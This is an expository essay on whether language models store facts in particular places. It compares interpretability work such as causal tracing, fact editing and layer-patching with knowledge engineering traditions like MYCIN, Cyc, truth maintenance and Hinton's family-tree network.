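# Knowledge engineering and the idea that language models store facts in particular places

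## Facts as triples, and the parts of a language model

Given the words "The capital of France is", a language model (a program that predicts text) will almost certainly continue with "Paris". Researchers often write as though a particular place in the model held this fact, and they speak of looking up, locating, editing and deleting facts. People have long done these things with knowledge bases, which are stores of explicit statements that software can query, add to and change. Putting human expertise into such a store became known as knowledge engineering in the 1970s, the decade of expert systems such as the medical program MYCIN. A language model is instead produced by training on a very large body of text, which adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good, without anyone writing statements into the model. Experiments are needed to tell whether the older terms fit language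 models, and the answer also depends on what "located" means.

### Triples and lookups

Most modern knowledge bases consist of fact triples, which are facts in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (France, capital, Paris). Together, triples form a network, with France and Paris as nodes and "capital" as the label on the line between them. A large knowledge base of this kind is called a knowledge graph. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972, though its current popularity dates from 2012, when Google announced its own Knowledge Graph. The paper also points out that not all knowledge fits in a single triple. "Santiago is the capital of Chile" fits, but "All capitals are cities" needs a rule, from which a program can then deduce that Santiago is a city. Experiments on language models have mostly used facts that fit in a single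 triple.

The knowledge graph that matters most here is Wikidata. The Wikimedia Foundation launched it in October 2012, and volunteers and their bots maintain it. It held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. Every item has an identifier beginning with Q, and every property, Wikidata's word for a relation, has one beginning with P. In an example from the Wikidata tutorial *The structure of Wikidata*, the first Star Wars film is Q17738, "director" is P57 and George Lucas is Q38222, so the statement that Lucas directed the film consists of three identifiers in a row.

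Barack Obama is Q76, and "place of birth" is P19. To find out where Obama was born, a user can send Wikidata this query, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, give as their example:

`SELECT ?y WHERE {wd:Q76 wdt:P19 ?y}`

The prefixes mark an item and a property, and `?y` is the blank. The program looks for triples that begin with Q76 and P19 and returns the third element. Here it returns a hospital. OpenSanctions, a database of politically prominent people that draws on Wikidata, lists "Kapiolani Medical Center for Women and Children" under Q76, because P19 is meant for the most specific birthplace known. A lookup returns only what someone entered, at the level of detail they chose, so a user who wants the city has to follow another link in the graph, from the hospital to its location.

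A language model is instead given a sentence to finish, such as "Barack Obama was born in". It assigns a probability to every word it could put next, and the likeliest word counts as the answer. Jiang and colleagues stress that this, unlike a query, comes with no guarantee of correctness or success. A language model also has no entry that is either present or absent, only probabilities over possible next words. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this difference with OpenAI's GPT-3. The model correctly gave "London" as Alan Turing's birthplace, with a probability of 83%. But it also completed "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington", at 21%, although Turing never married and Wikidata explicitly records that he had no spouse. Later models make fewer such mistakes and often decline to answer, but they still work by assigning probabilities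 to possible next words.

A user of a knowledge base expects, first, that each fact has an address. The capital of France is stored under France and P36, so a program can look it up directly, or list everything under France, without guessing.

The user also expects every query about a fact to give the same answer. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, describe this as drawing on "a single source of truth". The question "What is the capital of France?" and a sentence with the capital left blank should both produce Paris, because both lead to the same entry. Language models can fail to give consistent answers when the wording changes only slightly. Jiang and colleagues tested BERT, a Google model that fills gaps in sentences, on the maker of the Microsoft software DirectX. BERT ranked Intel above Microsoft for "DirectX is developed by", but put Microsoft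 narrowly ahead for "DirectX is created by".

An update should also replace the fact everywhere. Wikidata exists partly for this reason. Before it, the English article on Rome, the Italian one and the English list of Italian cities each gave a different population for the city. With one shared entry, a single correction reaches every article that draws on it. By contrast, in another of Razniewski and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Warrington", although he died in Wilmslow, and nothing in its output indicated which of the model's numbers to change. The researchers suspect the error came from reports about a plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, near Turing's birthplace, but they could not be sure. Methods designed for such corrections were only beginning to appear.

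Even real knowledge bases don't fully meet these expectations. Wikidata lets conflicting values stand side by side, each with its date and source, and editors mark some as preferred and others as deprecated. Everyone who looks up Rome's population in the same terms sees the same entries, but those entries may disagree. The list of expectations is also incomplete. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) cites five abilities that AlKhamissi and colleagues require of a language model before it qualifies as a knowledge base: access, editing, consistency, reasoning over the stored facts, and some explanation of how an answer came about. But talk of "locating" and "editing" facts relies on address, agreement and update.

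### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, has 28.

Write h(l) for the vector at some token position after layer l. Each layer computes two things and adds them to what was there before. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, set out the step like this:

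h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the contribution of attention, the part of the layer that moves information between positions. In GPT-type models, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The other term, m(l), comes from the MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. It multiplies its input by a matrix, passes the results through a function that suppresses many of them, and multiplies what remains by a second matrix. Researchers call the numbers between the two matrices the layer's neurons.

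Given "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the one for "is". An MLP layer at that position can't read the vector at "France" directly, so attention has to carry information over from there. That information may be little more than the name, or it may include facts about France that MLP layers at the earlier position have already added. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and "Paris" gets the highest probability.

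Applying the equation layer after layer gives, for a model with L layers,

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

so the final vector is the starting vector plus a contribution from every attention and MLP step along the way. Nothing in this arithmetic confines a fact to one layer, and nothing rules it out either. "Paris" might owe its high score to one large term or to thirty small ones. Nor can one simply read off the shares, because each layer computes its contribution from the running total, and removing an early term changes the later ones.

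A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular prompt, including the vectors h(l), the terms a(l) and m(l), and the neurons' values. They are gone when the computation is over. So if a model can name the capital of France in response to a new prompt, with no document to consult, whatever makes this possible must be in the weights. Researchers call what a model can recall in this way its parametric knowledge.

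*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that models literally store information about their training data, because one can use information theory to measure how much better the weights make the model at predicting that data. But one generally can't point to particular 1s and 0s in a model and say that they are a specific piece of that information, as one can with a text file.

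### What "located here" can mean

The claim that the capital of France is located in the middle MLP layers of some model could mean any of the following.

1. Recall: activations here carry the fact while the model produces its answer.
2. Storage: the weights here hold the fact, whether or not any prompt asks for it.
3. Editing: changing the weights here changes this fact and leaves others alone.

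In a knowledge base, a query reads the entry stored on disk, and changing the fact means overwriting that same entry. Claims about where a fact is read, where it is stored and where it can be changed are therefore more or less one claim. In a transformer, each of the three needs its own evidence.

The usual evidence about recall comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced. They add random noise to the vectors for the subject, which obscures what the sentence is about and makes the right answer improbable. Then they copy one activation from an undisturbed run into the damaged one. If the right answer becomes more probable, that activation carried information needed to produce it. They measure the effect as the probability of the right answer with the copied activation minus the probability without it. However, the activation may well hold information that weights several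 layers earlier put there. Meng and colleagues therefore use a separate experiment on weights to investigate where the model stores facts.

Storage is harder to test. Elhelo and colleagues look for a small set of neurons and attention components that is necessary, sufficient and specific. The set is necessary if the model loses the answer when they switch it off. To test whether it is sufficient, they replace "France" in the prompt with meaningless letters and copy in the set's activations from a normal run. If the set is sufficient, the model should answer "Paris" again. The set is specific if neither operation disturbs other facts. These tests all change activations, not weights. That makes almost no difference in the necessity test, because holding a neuron at zero for every prompt is equivalent to removing its weights. It does matter in the sufficiency test, because the copied activations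 already reflect the word "France" in the original prompt.

A model can stop answering with a fact without having lost it entirely. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained new facts into a model one after another and then tested it on the old ones. Some of the old facts no longer appeared in the model's answers at all. Yet where the training had consisted of repeated statements of the fact, a sentence expressing a lost fact kept about 69% of the gain in log-probability from the original training. When the model answered wrongly, it mostly gave the newest fact, even though much of the old one remained in its weights.

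The editing claim has the most straightforward test. Researchers alter the weights so that the model completes the triple (Paris, is located in, France) with Italy instead. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) score such an edit on whether the new answer appears, whether it also appears after a paraphrase such as "Paris is situated in", and whether neighbouring facts, such as Marseille being in France, stay the same. They argue that a high score does not prove the model kept the fact in the edited weights, because the experiment does not show whether the same change would have worked elsewhere. An edit could change the model's output without changing the stored fact.

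Storage of a fact is localized if a small set of weights holds that fact and little else. It is distributed if the fact depends on many parts of the model working together, each of which also helps store many other facts. It is redundant if more than one set of parts is enough to produce the answer. A redundantly stored fact could have two localized copies or two distributed ones. Redundancy makes the necessity test unreliable, because the model can still produce the answer with one copy switched off, which makes that copy look irrelevant. When storage is distributed, removing the parts behind one fact damages others.

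Recent evidence suggests that factual retrieval is both distributed and redundant. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only selected layers process Merkel's name, and gave the layers in between activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the layers in between were not needed. Across 2,000 prompts for each model, the shortest sufficient sets their search found averaged 5.91 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, counting the initial embedding of the name. For 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, a different set, longer and deeper in the model, was also sufficient. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common picture of facts sitting in specific MLP layers is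 "simplistic and misleading".

This is strong evidence about recall but less direct evidence about storage, because a layer can be necessary for recall without holding any part of the fact. It may only convert the vector into a form that later layers can use. Hochman and colleagues allow for this possibility in their definitions. They also leave open whether the model ever uses the backup routes when nobody is interfering with it.

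The localized view also has recent evidence. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes neurons in early layers that each seem to correspond to a single person or thing. Suppressing an entity's neurons impairs the model's recall of facts about it, and activating just one is often enough to steer the model towards those facts. This holds for a substantial subset of the entities, but not all. The paper calls these neurons "access points", which seems about right. A neuron that gives access to everything the model can recall about Merkel is more like an index card than like the triple (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German), and the weights that supply "German" could still be spread over half a dozen later layers.

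## MYCIN and Cyc, where knowledge was a store of written statements

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. A group at Stanford University began work on it in 1972, and people wrote in all the medical knowledge it used. They could literally look up, correct or delete a piece of that knowledge, so MYCIN is a good standard for judging claims that the same can be done with language models.

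*Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the MYCIN project's experiments. Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, describes an expert system as a knowledge base plus an inference engine, a separate program that draws conclusions from it. This separation let the Stanford group later replace all the medical knowledge and use the same engine for problems in engineering and tax advice.

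### One rule, worked through

MYCIN recorded what it had on a patient as triples, much like those in Wikidata. An example from van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, is

`(IDENTITY ORGANISM-1 PSEUDOMONAS 0.8)`

which puts the attribute first, then the object, then the value. The number at the end is a certainty factor. It runs from −1, for certainly false, to 1, for certainly true, so this organism is probably Pseudomonas. The triple was not a new device even then. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, calls it common in AI and points to earlier versions in the programming languages LISP and SAIL.

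General medical knowledge took the form of rules, of which there were eventually about 500. Shortliffe gives one that concerns organisms with a negative Gram stain (a standard dye test), a rod shape and a need for air. If an organism meets all three conditions, there is strong evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli. The expert behind the rule gave it a certainty factor of 0.8. Suppose MYCIN already has the stain at 1.0, the shape at 0.8 and the need for air at 0.6. It takes the lowest of these as its confidence in the conditions together, and multiplies by the rule's own factor:

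min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Had any condition scored 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have dropped the rule. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the two results, X and Y, as

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

so that a second result of 0.5 would raise 0.48 to 0.74. Take the second rule out, run the case again, and the answer is 0.48. Nobody has to rewrite the first rule, or even look at it.

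People could also add a rule to MYCIN without working it into a flowchart, because the program automatically listed each rule under the attributes whose values it could determine. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by trying the rules listed for that attribute. If a rule needed something not yet known, finding it became a new goal. When the rules ran out, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer.

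People and other parts of the program could also read the rules. Most conditions followed a few fixed patterns, such as `(SAME CNTXT SITE BLOOD)`, which tests whether a culture came from blood. A subprogram could therefore search the rules by content and print them in English. In one of van Melle's examples, a user asks why MYCIN has ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN cites a rule that could have led to streptococcus and explains that it failed because it requires a round organism, and this one was already known not to be round.

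All this comes close to the address, agreement and update that a user expects of a knowledge base. But the rules were not fully independent. One expert wanted MYCIN to consider a certain kind of skin lesion only if it already had reason to suspect Pseudomonas, so that rule had to wait until the other rules about the organism's identity had run. The group also disagreed about how to set certainty factors. Some thought an expert could judge each rule by itself, while others wanted to compare it with existing rules that used similar evidence or reached similar conclusions. Since one new rule could change a consultation in unfamiliar ways, Shortliffe recommends rerunning old cases after a change to look for side effects. People who edit language models check neighbouring facts for much the same reason.

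Some of MYCIN's expertise wasn't in its rules. Its early method for choosing among suitable drugs was ordinary program code, and MYCIN couldn't explain these choices well because its explanations worked by retrieving rules. Even a rule could leave out most of what a doctor would want to know. One advised against tetracycline for young children without including the reason, which is that their bones and teeth are still developing. Contrary to what the group had assumed, a knowledge base good enough for solving cases wasn't good enough for teaching students. The book's last chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, describes MYCIN's knowledge as "compiled", with the intermediate steps gone.

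MYCIN gave good advice, though. Specialists from outside Stanford rated its recommendations on difficult cases alongside those of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, and disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with the faculty. The group never tried MYCIN on the hospital wards, and stopped developing its knowledge base in 1978.

### The bottleneck, and Cyc

According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the name "knowledge engineering" probably came from Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of DENDRAL, the chemistry program that MYCIN grew out of. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), Feigenbaum describes the knowledge engineer as practicing the art of applying AI methods to problems that require an expert's knowledge. The engineer has to acquire the knowledge, represent it, and use it to construct and explain lines of reasoning.

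Acquiring the knowledge turned out to be the slow part, and people in the field came to call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. With MYCIN, an expert normally stated a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into a rule. The MYCIN group built tools to let experts do this alone, but reported that its attempts to rely less on knowledge engineers were largely unsuccessful. The group also considered having a program read medical journals, but the program would have needed simplified transcripts of the articles, and preparing those seemed to require as much intellectual work as writing the rules directly.

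In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) complained of unrealistic expectations about what such programs could do, and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. According to *Knowledge Engineering Using Large Language Models* (Allen, Stork and Groth, 2023), it was clear by the early 1990s that expert systems were expensive to maintain and hard to adapt.

The programs also lacked knowledge that nobody would think to ask an expert for. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a foetus, and MYCIN accepted it. Its builders could have added a rule against that mistake, but there is no end to such rules, and they have little to do with infectious disease.

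In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to put common sense into a knowledge base by hand. The subtitle of an early paper he published with Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd gives the aim as overcoming "Brittleness and Knowledge Acquisition Bottlenecks", which makes the debt to knowledge engineering explicit. The plan was for people to enter knowledge until the program had enough to understand ordinary text, and it could then acquire most of the rest by reading.

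Cyc's language, CycL, is a form of logic. It can express a simple fact as a triple with the relation in front:

`(#$capitalCity #$France #$Paris)`

It can also express rules, for example that people stop buying things once they die. Many common-sense statements have exceptions or hold only in some settings, so Cyc's designers stopped trying to keep the whole store consistent. They divided it into "microtheories", which are contexts with their own assumptions. A microtheory for reasoning about a novel can contain the statement that vampires exist, even if another microtheory contains the statement that they don't.

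In *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (1995), Lenat reported that the project had taken about a person-century of work. The knowledge base then had roughly 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms, and it later grew to tens of millions of statements. Lenat's company, Cycorp, found customers for it in business and government, and in a 2023 paper Lenat and Gary Marcus were still proposing Cyc as a source of reliable reasoning for language models. But the program never took over most of its own education, as had been hoped. Instead, neural networks became able to learn everyday knowledge from ordinary text at scale, without their designers writing any of it down.

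The plan for acquiring the knowledge failed, but that is a separate matter from how well a store works once it's full. Cyc could show the steps behind an answer, which a language model generally can't, so it seems too quick to call this history a simple defeat for written knowledge, as some accounts do.

### What makes something a knowledge base

While these projects were under way, a few researchers tried to state exactly what the projects assumed. Brian Cantwell Smith's 1982 doctoral thesis, *Reflection and Semantics in a Procedural Language*, set out what he called the knowledge representation hypothesis. Smith's hypothesis was that any intelligent machine will contain parts that an outside observer can naturally read as statements of what the machine knows, and that these same parts help cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge. They would do so through their form alone, whatever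 meaning the observer attaches to them.

MYCIN's rules meet both conditions. Anyone can read the rule about Enterobacteriaceae as a statement, and removing it changes the diagnosis. Both conditions matter because a comment in the code is readable but has no effect on the answers, and the computer's circuitry affects every answer but contains no medical statements.

Claiming that some of a language model's weights store the capital of France is more or less claiming that Smith's hypothesis holds of those weights. Causal tracing bears mainly on the second condition, since it shows that certain activations affect the answer. It doesn't show whether anything there can be read as "Paris is the capital of France" or only as something like "this is about France". The correspondence with Smith's hypothesis is only a resemblance, as Meng and colleagues adapted causal tracing from causal mediation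 analysis, a statistical method for finding the intermediate steps by which a cause has its effect.

Hector Levesque defined a knowledge base without reference to its parts at all. In *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation* (1984), he characterized it by what one can ask it and tell it. Where KB is a knowledge base and L is a language for making statements, the two operations are

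TELL: KB × L → KB

ASK: KB × L → {yes, no, unknown}

TELL takes a knowledge base and a statement and produces a new knowledge base. ASK takes the same inputs and returns one of three answers. One can define both operations precisely by treating a knowledge base as the set of all the ways the world might be that are consistent with the statements added so far. Using TELL to add the statement that Santiago is the capital of Chile removes every possible world in which that's false. ASK returns "yes" if a statement is true in all the worlds that remain, "no" if it's false in all of them, and "unknown" otherwise.

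On this account, two questions with the same meaning get the same answer, because they are true in the same worlds. The knowledge base also includes every consequence of the statements added to it. If we add that all capitals are cities, then Santiago is a city in every remaining world. Real programs fall short of this, because working out every consequence can take forever.

Levesque defines a knowledge base as the set of worlds not yet ruled out, so a single fact has no location in it. An engineer may implement that set as a list of triples, but the definition doesn't require it. Whether a language model works as a knowledge base is therefore a separate question from whether its facts have locations. A model with distributed storage could still give perfectly consistent answers, and storing each fact in its own place wouldn't stop a model from contradicting itself.

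The basic TELL operation can only remove possible worlds, never bring any back, so correcting a mistake requires retracting a statement instead. Suppose a knowledge base contains the statement that Turing died in Warrington and the rule that a person dies in only one town. Using TELL to add that he died in Wilmslow leaves no possible world that satisfies all the statements, and the answer to every question becomes trivially "yes".

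### Taking things back

Doctors using MYCIN sometimes wanted to change an answer they had given earlier in a consultation. By then MYCIN might have used the answer in several rules and fed the resulting conclusions into further rules. To undo only the affected steps, it would have needed to record the source of each part of every certainty factor. Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN, judged the necessary data structures too large and complicated for a feature doctors would seldom use. So MYCIN erased all its conclusions, kept the doctor's other answers and started again. The doctor had to wait while it did this, but no conclusions based on the old answer remained.

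Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that records the reasons for beliefs. It works alongside a problem-solving program and has a node for each statement. A node is "in" if the system currently has a good reason to believe the statement, and "out" if it doesn't. The main kind of reason, or justification, consists of two lists of nodes, and it's valid when every node on the first list is in and every node on the second is out.

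Suppose a medical program recommends penicillin. The justification for the recommendation lists two statements that must be in, "the organism is a streptococcus" and "the patient tolerates penicillin". The program assumes the second statement by default, so the justification for that statement has an empty first list and a second list with one entry, "there is a record of a penicillin allergy". As long as that entry is out, the assumption is in and so is the recommendation.

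Then someone finds a record of an allergy. The allergy node comes in, so the assumption goes out, and so does the recommendation unless it has another valid justification. If the record turns out to belong to a different patient, the allergy node goes out and the recommendation returns. No one has to remember that the penicillin recommendation depended on whether the patient had an allergy. The system also doesn't accept beliefs whose only justification is each other. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions responsible and withdraws one of them.

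The name "truth maintenance" slightly overstates what the system does, since it can't check whether anything is true. Doyle later preferred "reason maintenance". The system keeps conclusions consistent with the reasons recorded for them, and it relies on the problem-solving program to supply a justification with every conclusion. If that program leaves out a reason, the system can't use it to decide which conclusions to withdraw.

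### Newell, Forsythe and the idea of knowledge as a thing

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits Allen Newell with bringing production rules, the type of rule MYCIN used, into AI. But Newell objected to equating knowledge with stored statements. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), he argued that knowledge is something an observer ascribes to a whole system to predict what it will do, not a structure inside it.

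Newell's argument starts from a principle of rationality, that an agent will choose an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. An observer who knows the agent's goals can therefore work out what it must know for its behaviour to make sense, without looking inside it. Newell defined knowledge as whatever makes sense of an agent's behaviour in this way. Data structures belong to a lower level, which he called the symbol level. They can represent knowledge only together with processes that access and use it. For example, MYCIN's rules could not recommend a treatment without a program to apply them.

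On Newell's view, an engineer can still change what a system knows by changing an entry, but the entry alone doesn't determine how the system's knowledge has changed. If MYCIN had two rules leading to the same diagnosis, deleting one might not change its advice on any case. Newell would say that the system still knew how to make the diagnosis, even though the engineer had deleted a rule.

One can object that the knowledge level is too idealized. Real systems miss consequences of what they know, and someone repairing MYCIN needs to find the faulty rule, not an account of the program's rational behaviour. Newell accepted that predictions at the knowledge level are incomplete and sometimes fail. If anything, though, these failures show why what a program knows should be distinguished from the statements it stores, since a program can contain a statement and fail to use it.

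In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), the anthropologist Diana Forsythe drew on fieldwork among builders of expert systems. The knowledge engineers she observed treated knowledge as something in experts' heads that an engineer could extract and transfer to a machine. She argued that this view left out what experts do but can't put into words, and what they know only as members of a group with shared habits. It also hid the engineers' own role in deciding what counted as knowledge and filling gaps with their own assumptions.

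The MYCIN group's writings partly support her view. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* defines knowledge engineering as "mapping an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base", as if the knowledge already existed in a form that could be mapped. But van Melle reports that some experts thought writing rules had helped them formalize their own view of the subject, and that they became more consistent in their decisions. *Major Lessons from This Work* says that engineers "transform" expertise into usable form. So at least some builders had noticed that extracting knowledge changed it, although they had no good word for this.

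### What researchers on neural networks took over

By 2023 researchers, including specialists in knowledge engineering, regularly used that field's vocabulary for language models. Allen and colleagues trace a continuous history from Feigenbaum through knowledge graphs to language models. They distinguish two views of language models, as tools for building knowledge bases and as knowledge bases themselves. In *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, Pan, Razniewski and colleagues write of extracting parametric knowledge, injecting explicit knowledge into models and making models forget. Simon Razniewski had co-written the earlier comparison of language models and knowledge bases that used Alan Turing as an example.

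The two fields share a vocabulary and, in Razniewski's case, an author. This overlap doesn't show where the first people to locate and edit facts in neural networks got their terms, because their experiments came earlier. Knowledge engineering also borrowed terms from machine learning, such as "parametric", which Patrick Lewis and colleagues had used in 2020 to contrast memory in a model's weights with documents that the model looks up.

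Some of the words changed meaning between knowledge engineering and language model research. A knowledge engineer extracted knowledge from a person and put it into a program. Researchers now extract it from the program, so the language model has replaced the expert as the source. Forsythe's criticism also applies here, since the result depends partly on how the researcher asks. "Inject" can mean training facts into the weights, but Pan and colleagues use it for methods that fetch documents and give them to the model with the question, which leaves the weights unchanged. Updating MYCIN meant changing a rule, whereas updating a language model in this sense means changing weights that other facts may also depend on.

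Truth maintenance was probably the most useful technique left behind in the move from knowledge engineering to language models. Doyle's method needs a justification for each conclusion when the program draws it, and training a language model doesn't produce these justifications. Pan and colleagues see an advantage in this, because knowledge engineers needed elaborate methods to reconcile conflicting information, whereas training combines it automatically, in a way that nobody entirely understands. But training also leaves no list of which conclusions depend on which facts. Meng and colleagues' editing method doesn't identify the other answers that depended on the old fact, and in later tests those answers often failed to change.

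MYCIN had no truth maintenance either, but it managed without it because it worked out its conclusions afresh from the corrected answers. A language model also computes every answer afresh, so if it derives a consequence from the edited fact while answering, the consequence should change too. But if it learned the consequence separately, from another sentence in its training text, the edit may leave it untouched. The model's answers look the same in both cases until someone makes the edit. The nearest equivalent of MYCIN's restart would be to correct the training text and train the model again, which is far too expensive for a single fact.

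Some researchers have tried to give language models a similar store of written statements. In *BeliefBank* (2021), Nora Kassner and colleagues stored a model's answers in a separate memory, along with constraints such as "a bird can't be a fish". A solver then looked for answers that contradicted each other and flipped some of them, which made the stored answers more consistent and more accurate. The solver changed only the stored answers, not the model's weights.

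## Hinton's family-tree network and the dispute over distributed beliefs

Two years after Lenat started Cyc, Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) described a small neural network that learned a hundred fact triples, such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer), from two family trees, one English and one Italian. Nobody had decided in advance how the network should store these facts.

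Hinton borrowed explicitly from written forms of knowledge. He drew "John hit Mary" as part of a semantic net, a diagram in which labelled links join concepts, and then asked how neural units could represent such structures. Semantic nets were a forerunner of the knowledge graph. The simplest way to represent one in a neural network is to give each concept its own unit. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call this a local representation and note that the structure of the network then mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

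### What the network learned

Each tree has 12 people. The network has 24 input units for the first person in a triple and 12 for the relationship, with one unit on in each group. The person units feed a layer of 6 units, and the relationship units feed another layer of 6. Both of these layers feed a central layer of 12. The central layer feeds another layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, one for each possible answer. Given Colin and "has-aunt", the network should turn on two output units, because Colin has two aunts.

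The trees contain 104 such triples. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, going through the set 1,500 times, until it answered every one correctly, and then tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. The test was small, but a program that only looked up stored triples would have answered none of the four.

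The weights leading into the six "person" units show which features of people the network learned to use. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The triples have no labels for generation or branch, but the network learned both because they help predict the answers. None of the six person units encoded sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman). One of the six relationship units predicted only the sex of the answer.

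Hinton describes storage of this kind as a set of "micro-inferences". Suppose a unit is active whenever the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, as "has-husband" does in these families. The unit can then make old people more likely answers. It helps to store the marriage of every old couple rather than recording any one marriage.

Each person in this network has their own input unit. The six weights leading out of Colin's unit determine the pattern that represents him, but the facts about him have no such specific location. One also can't query those facts from either end, as one can in a knowledge graph, because the network only fills in the third term of a triple. Hinton would have preferred it to work from any two terms, but that would have required a larger network, which would have learned more slowly.

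Changing the weights to add a fact about one person also changes the network's answers about people with similar patterns. Hinton counts this as an advantage because it is how the network generalizes, but it is an unwanted side effect for someone who wants to correct a single fact. On the four test questions, the network always tended slightly to pick the corresponding person in the other family as well.

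### Two facts in one matrix

Before Hinton's network, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen each described a simpler kind of distributed memory in 1972. This linear associative memory stores pairs of vectors, a key and a value, in a single matrix. Multiplying the matrix by a key should give back its value, which one can check by hand.

Let the key for France be (0.6, 0.8) and its value, standing for Paris, be (10, 5). Let the key for Chile be (0.8, −0.6) and its value, standing for Santiago, be (5, 10). To store a pair, multiply each number in the value by each number in the key. For France this gives 10 × 0.6 = 6 and 10 × 0.8 = 8 in the first row, then 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4 in the second. Do the same for Chile and add the two results:

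```
 France         Chile          memory
 6   8          4  −3          10   5
 3   4     +    8  −6     =    11  −2
```

To recall the capital of France, multiply the memory by France's key:

10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10

11 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 5

This is Paris, exactly. Chile's key gives (5, 10) in the same way. It works because the two keys are at right angles, which means that their dot product, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6), is zero. Written out in general, the answer for France is

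Paris × (France · France) + Santiago × (Chile · France)

and here the first dot product is 1 and the second is 0.

Each of the four numbers in the memory is the sum of a number from the France matrix and a number from the Chile matrix, so no single one stores the capital of France. Subtracting the France matrix changes all four numbers but removes only the fact about France. France's key then returns (0, 0), while Chile's still returns (5, 10). A fact can therefore be edited separately even if it has no place of its own. The editing method ROME relies on this when it treats a matrix inside GPT as an associative memory.

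The trouble starts when keys overlap. Give Chile the key (1, 0) instead, so that its dot product with France's key is 0.6. The memory becomes

```
11   8
13   4
```

and France now returns (13, 11), which is Paris plus 0.6 of Santiago. That is still nearer to Paris than to Santiago, but not by much. A matrix with two columns has room for only two keys at right angles, so a third fact would have to interfere with at least one of the others. Bigger matrices have room for more. But a network that generalizes the way Hinton's did needs similar keys for similar things, so some of the overlap is there for a good reason.

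### An argument that there are no beliefs

Three philosophers, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), drew a much larger conclusion from distributed storage. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they argue that if certain neural networks are good models of human memory, then people have no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston. They defend only this conditional claim and leave open whether such networks are good models. Philosophers call the view that people have no beliefs eliminativism.

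Their first premise concerns folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. In this practice, people treat beliefs as separate items with their own meanings and effects, an assumption the paper calls propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel in the village has shut for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. A butler tells him that he spent the night at the hotel and came back on the train, and Clouseau concludes that he is lying. Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and people ordinarily assume that one of these explanations is correct.

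Older models of memory fit this picture well. In a semantic network, one can delete a single proposition or check whether a search reached it. The same is true of models built from production rules like MYCIN's.

Ramsey and his co-authors trained a network of 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). An output near 1 meant true and an output near 0 meant false. This network, Network A, also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which weren't in its training set. They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". A semantic network would store the new proposition as one more node with its links, but the differences between A and B were scattered through the weights, and none of them amounted to the belief that fish have eggs.

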